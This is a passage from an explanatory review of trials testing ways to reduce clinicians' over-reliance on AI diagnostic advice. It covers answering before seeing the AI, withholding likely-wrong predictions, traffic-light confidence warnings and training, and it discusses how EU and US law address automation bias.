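In Jabbour's experiment with a biased model, g was 2.9 and h was 11.3 for clinicians who saw no explanations, and half of the predictions were biased. At that rate, a measure that removes half the harm is worthwhile even if it also removes all the benefit. If only 5% of predictions were biased, it would be worthwhile only if it removed less than about a tenth of the benefit. Researchers often plant errors in half of their cases, so a measure that raises accuracy in their experiments could still lower it in a hospital where errors are rarer.

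### Who answers first

The simplest measure is to have clinicians record a provisional answer before they see the AI's output. Fogliato and colleagues tried this with veterinary radiologists in 2022. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, so the measure reduced the benefit of correct predictions as well as the harm from incorrect ones. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. The extra step did not make them slower overall.

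*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders when doctors used a language model. Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, each had an hour to work through up to six written cases. They used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to analyse each case independently, compare its answer with the doctor's, and criticize both.

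The researchers randomly assigned 27 physicians to see the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 first answered using ordinary references such as Google and PubMed, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, and finally kept or revised those answers. Two physicians graded the answers without knowing which group had written them.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary references only | 75% |
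| AI after the physician's own answer | 82% |
| AI before the physician's own answer | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Physicians scored clearly higher with the AI than with ordinary references, whether they saw it first or second. Those who saw it first scored 3.0 percentage points higher than those who saw it second (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. Physicians who saw the AI first also scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score that matter most for the patient.

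This result doesn't show that seeing the AI first is safer. The AI scored 12 points higher than unaided physicians, so whichever order gave it more influence would tend to raise scores. If it had been less accurate than the physicians, more influence would have lowered scores. Everett and colleagues did not report results separately for good and bad advice, so the trial can't show how either order affects the harm from wrong predictions.

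The physicians who answered first showed a hint of that harm. After they saw the AI's analysis, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. Some physicians in the other group may have been misled as often or more often, but they gave no answer before seeing it, so no one can count how often the analysis made their answers worse.

The 75% also comes from the first answers of the group that saw the AI second. That group answered each case twice, so some of its 7-point gain could have come from reconsidering. The other group's gain comes from comparing different physicians. Everett and colleagues randomized whole sessions of up to five people rather than individuals, which makes chance differences between the groups more likely.

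A second problem is that the AI's opinion wasn't independent when the physician answered first. Answering first kept the AI from influencing the physician, but the system received her answers along with the case and did not always follow instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 14 cases when it had received them and in 1 when it hadn't. Lopez and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations.

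Software could avoid both problems by analysing the case before the doctor types anything and hiding the result until she has committed to an answer. Neither group in the trial used software this way.

In the earlier trial on the same cases, physicians with access to unmodified GPT-4 barely did better than those without it. Everett and colleagues attribute the larger gains in their trial to their system's structured comparison of the physician's and the AI's opinions. They may be right, but both groups in their trial had access to the comparison, so the trial can't isolate its effect. Participants in their trial also had more practice with such tools (8% had never used one, compared with 32% in the earlier trial) and pasted in the whole case instead of having to work out what to ask.

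Answering before seeing the AI takes longer. Among physicians who followed the instructions, those who answered first spent an average of 723 seconds on each case, compared with 631 seconds for those who saw the AI first. In *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), ophthalmologists recognized the danger of anchoring on an AI's output but worried that measures against it would slow them down.

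### Hiding predictions that are probably wrong

If a system could detect when its prediction was likely to be wrong, it could withhold that prediction and leave the decision to the clinician. This is called *selective prediction*. Developers often estimate its value by simulation, using the AI's answer where the system would show one and a clinician's unaided answer where it wouldn't. This method assumes that clinicians who know the AI has withheld a prediction behave like clinicians who never had an AI.

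Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested that assumption in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025). They recruited 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states. About three quarters were physicians, and the rest were nurse practitioners or physician assistants. As in the group's earlier experiment, the clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or COPD was causing a patient's breathing failure. This time they also chose treatments: antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics (drugs that clear excess fluid) for heart failure, and steroids for COPD.

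The cases came from 45 real patients. A real model scored each patient from 0 to 100 for each of three diseases, and 75% of the resulting 135 predictions were right. The researchers picked out 28 predictions that were nearly all wrong (10% accuracy), leaving 107 that were mostly right (91%). Each clinician judged three patients without AI and then six with it. For three of those six, at least one prediction was among the 28. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of any prediction among the 28.

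The table shows results for those 28 predictions only. The last column gives the results when the researchers withheld them.

| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Disease absent but diagnosed | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Disease present but missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Correct treatment decision | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment not needed but given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
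| Treatment needed but not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Showing clinicians wrong predictions lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 10 points, and withholding them recovered 8 of those points. For treatment, doing so recovered only 5 of the 12 points lost. The paper's appendix gives slightly lower figures for diagnosis, with the same pattern.

All of that recovery came from fewer false alarms. Clinicians missed about as many diseases and treatments when the AI withheld its prediction as when it gave a wrong one. When it withheld its prediction, missed diagnoses rose from 39% without AI to 46%, and missed treatments rose from 31% to 42%, relative increases of 18% and 35%. Only the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant.

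Depending on the treatment, a hospital might reasonably accept or refuse more missed treatments in exchange for fewer unneeded ones. If one missed treatment does as much harm as several unneeded ones, as may be true of antibiotics for pneumonia, withholding predictions could leave patients worse off than having no AI, even where accuracy looks almost the same.

Withholding predictions can also reduce accuracy when the predictions are right. It did not in this experiment, because the researchers still showed almost all the right predictions. On the 107 mostly right predictions, diagnostic accuracy rose from 80% without AI to 86% in both groups. If the two sets are weighted by their share of the 135 predictions, showing all the predictions would raise diagnostic accuracy by about 2.7 points on average, and withholding the 28 bad ones would raise it by about 4.3.

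The researchers used the right answers to decide which predictions to hide, so that they could study clinicians' reactions separately from the quality of the selection. A real system could not choose so well, because it has to rely on something like its own uncertainty, which will lead it to hide some right predictions and show some wrong ones. Hiding a wrong prediction raised diagnostic accuracy by 8 points. Hiding a right one would lower it by about 6, if clinicians then did as well as they do without AI. To raise accuracy overall, more than 6/(8 + 6), or 43%, of the hidden predictions would have to be wrong. Hiding predictions at random would fall well below that threshold, since only about a fifth belonged to the wrong set. The threshold would be higher if the message itself makes clinicians do worse than they would alone, as it seemed to for treatment.

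Wrong predictions appeared to do more harm among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whose diagnostic accuracy fell by 21 points, than among physicians, whose accuracy fell by 6. Withholding the predictions recovered most of the loss in each group. The study was too small to test the difference between the groups, with only about 66 participants who weren't physicians.

### When the system says nothing

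Clinicians may take it as reassurance when the AI gives no output, which would explain why they miss more disease in those cases. Users of software that flags problems have learned that no flag means no problem, and a doctor could easily carry that habit over to a system where no output means something different.

Jabbour and colleagues tried to prevent this misreading but did not test whether it happened. Before seeing any AI output, clinicians in the withholding group had to choose the correct meaning of the message from three options. The correct option was that the model's prediction was being withheld and might or might not have been that the patient had the disease. The researchers acknowledge that a clinician could pass this check and still feel reassured by the message later.

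If clinicians did feel reassured when the AI told them it was deferring, they were mistaken, because the message was, if anything, a reason to suspect disease. Always giving the more common answer would have been right for 53.5% of the withheld predictions, compared with 68% of all predictions. So about half of the withheld predictions concerned a disease the patient had, compared with about a third overall. The clinicians had no way of knowing this, but a hospital could calculate these proportions for its own system and tell its clinicians.

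The researchers offer two other explanations. First, a clinician who sees a high score for heart failure and nothing for pneumonia may think of heart failure more readily. This could not happen in an earlier experiment by Bondi and colleagues, in which people looked for animals in photographs, because the AI gave either its whole answer or none of it. In that experiment, deferral reduced the harm from wrong predictions. Second, the deferral message may have made cases seem harder and led clinicians to reason more slowly, which some research links to more diagnostic errors. Clinicians did rate cases as harder when the AI deferred, but the average rose only from 1.17 to 1.27 on a four-step scale.

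The order of the cases is another possible cause. Everyone judged the patients without AI first, so tiredness could have made them miss more treatments later. Both AI groups did miss more treatments than at the start, which is consistent with tiredness. But on the mostly right predictions, the same clinicians missed slightly fewer than at the start, although the AI's help could have offset any tiredness there. A group that judged all nine patients without AI would have shown whether the order mattered.

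Researchers could test the reassurance explanation directly by varying the message clinicians see when the model defers. Some would see "the model defers to you", some a blank, and some how often patients have the disease in such cases. If the last group missed fewer diagnoses, the wording would be the cause, and a hospital could fix it cheaply. Agarwal and colleagues propose sending each whole case to either the AI or a radiologist, which would avoid partly hidden output.

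### A traffic light beside the advice

With a warning, the clinician still sees the prediction but also learns how much to trust it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested a warning in the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (June 2026). Seventy-two physicians trained to use language models each worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the recommendations.

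Half of the design repeats the group's earlier trial with GPT-4o. The researchers added what they call a nudge, which a randomly chosen group of physicians saw with the recommendations. The top of the panel showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to remind physicians that it makes mistakes. Below that, each recommendation had its own accuracy rating and a coloured light.

The rating was the average of three language models' confidence in the recommendation. In the trial's registered plan, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, these were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher than that but below 100%, and green only if all three models rated their confidence at 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90% and the models rate a recommendation at 95%, 90% and 70%,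 the average is 85% and the light is red.

Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw only the recommendations (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This difference is an average over all six cases, and the trial's abstract doesn't report separate results for flawed and sound recommendations. The nudge could have raised scores by about 15 points on the flawed cases and left the others unchanged. It could also have raised scores by 20 points on the flawed cases and lowered them by 5 on the sound ones by making physicians too suspicious. Both effects would produce about the same average in the trial, because half of the cases had errors. In a hospital where 5% of recommendations were wrong, the first effect would raise the average score by about 0.8 points, and the second would lower it by about 3.7.

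The physicians got both components, so the trial can't show which one worked. The traffic light seems more likely to have worked than the general information about accuracy. Such information made no detectable difference in the study of GPs by Pálfi and colleagues, and a doctor can't use it to work out which of the six recommendations to doubt.

A colored light showing how three language models rate ChatGPT's advice can reduce harm from incorrect recommendations if the models detect the errors. "Nudge" may be a misleading word for the light, because it gave physicians extra evidence about each case, much like a second opinion from a panel. The planted errors may also have been unusually easy to detect. The researchers had changed the recommendations to make them wrong, so a model might easily detect that they differed from its own. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake on a misleading case,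 other models may make the same one and rate the bad advice highly, and one of the three raters in the plan was ChatGPT's own underlying model. An orange or even green light in such a case could make the error more convincing.

A better test would use the model's own mistakes and report how often each colour appeared with right and wrong advice. The plan's rule for green is so strict that most recommendations in everyday use would probably be orange or red. Physicians who see a warning every time may start to ignore it, and a single 75-minute session is too short to test this.

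The sample also limits how far the result applies to other hospitals. The registered plan was to recruit doctors in Pakistan who had completed at least 10 hours of training with a language model, including practice in judging its answers. These doctors may have been better than most at acting on a red light, or already so careful that the light helped them less.

### Training and written reasons

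Teaching clinicians how AI systems fail might help them catch more mistakes, but the evidence that it does is weak. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians who had completed a 20-hour course still scored much lower when half of the advice was flawed, and the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Cusacovich and colleagues point to work suggesting that language models help physicians more when combined with training. But training could raise the average benefit by making doctors follow good advice more often, without making them better at rejecting bad advice.

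A trial of training would have to randomly assign clinicians to be trained or not, then give both groups the same mix of correct and incorrect predictions. It should also retest both groups some months later, because the training might teach a lasting skill or only make clinicians suspicious for a while. Suspicious clinicians would reject more correct predictions as well as more incorrect ones.

Another approach is to make it harder for clinicians to accept predictions carelessly, by adding features that make them slow down and think before deciding. Researchers call this *cognitive forcing*. For example, software might require a doctor to type a reason before accepting a recommendation. Jabbour and colleagues note that such features may work only for people with enough expertise in the task. This makes sense, because a pause only gives a doctor time to use knowledge she already has.

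Some of these trials required something similar. In both of Qazi's trials, graders scored the evidence physicians gave for and against each diagnosis, so physicians had to write reasons to do well. In the first trial they did so, and flawed advice still lowered their scores by 14 points. Chanda and colleagues made physicians rate every cited passage before they could continue, and many still replaced correct answers with the AI's incorrect ones. Neither Qazi's first trial nor Chanda's had a group that could skip the reasoning, so the requirement might have helped somewhat, but it clearly didn't prevent most of the errors.

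A doctor using a language model can meet the requirement without thinking, because the model's answer includes reasons she can copy. Asking only why she accepts the advice may even lead her to collect evidence in its favour. It might work better to ask what she would expect to find if the advice were wrong, and whether she has looked for it. If the AI diagnosed pneumonia in the man with breathing failure, this question would prompt his doctor to check for swollen legs and other signs of heart failure. Researchers would still have to measure how often the question led doctors to abandon correct advice, and how soon they began typing the same few words every time.

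### What the law assumes

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, which include many medical ones, so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, which the article names "automation bias".

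These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 moved the start dates for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

The experiments give little reason to think that awareness alone helps much. Everett and colleagues reminded participants that the AI's output could contain errors and encouraged them to challenge it, but some still gave worse answers after seeing it. Clinicians need the power to override predictions, but they had it in nearly all of the experiments that found harm from wrong predictions, and they didn't use it because they thought the prediction was right. Article 14 sets no standard for how many errors an overseer should catch, so a company could meet its wording without finding out how many its overseers do catch.

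US law relies on a different safeguard, the clinician's own review. Under a 2016 act of Congress, some software that gives clinicians recommendations doesn't count as a medical device, so it doesn't need FDA authorization. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify, so the exemption matters most for tools that work from written records and medical literature. The FDA explained how it applies the act in guidance issued in January 2026.

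The view that explanations can help physicians verify a diagnosis is widely shared. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology study, starts from this view but notes that the effect of different explanation formats is unclear.

Clinicians who can check the basis for a prediction may still check it poorly. The system built by Chanda and colleagues showed physicians the passages behind each answer, which is close to what the US rule calls for. Yet physicians who had started with the right answer usually dropped it if they thought a passage supported the AI's wrong one, and the US rule does not protect against that.

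The intensive-care doctors who stopped most of the unsafe drug doses resisted bad advice best. They seem to have relied on their own knowledge of normal doses rather than on the software's explanations. Clinicians who lack that knowledge are the most likely to need the software's advice.
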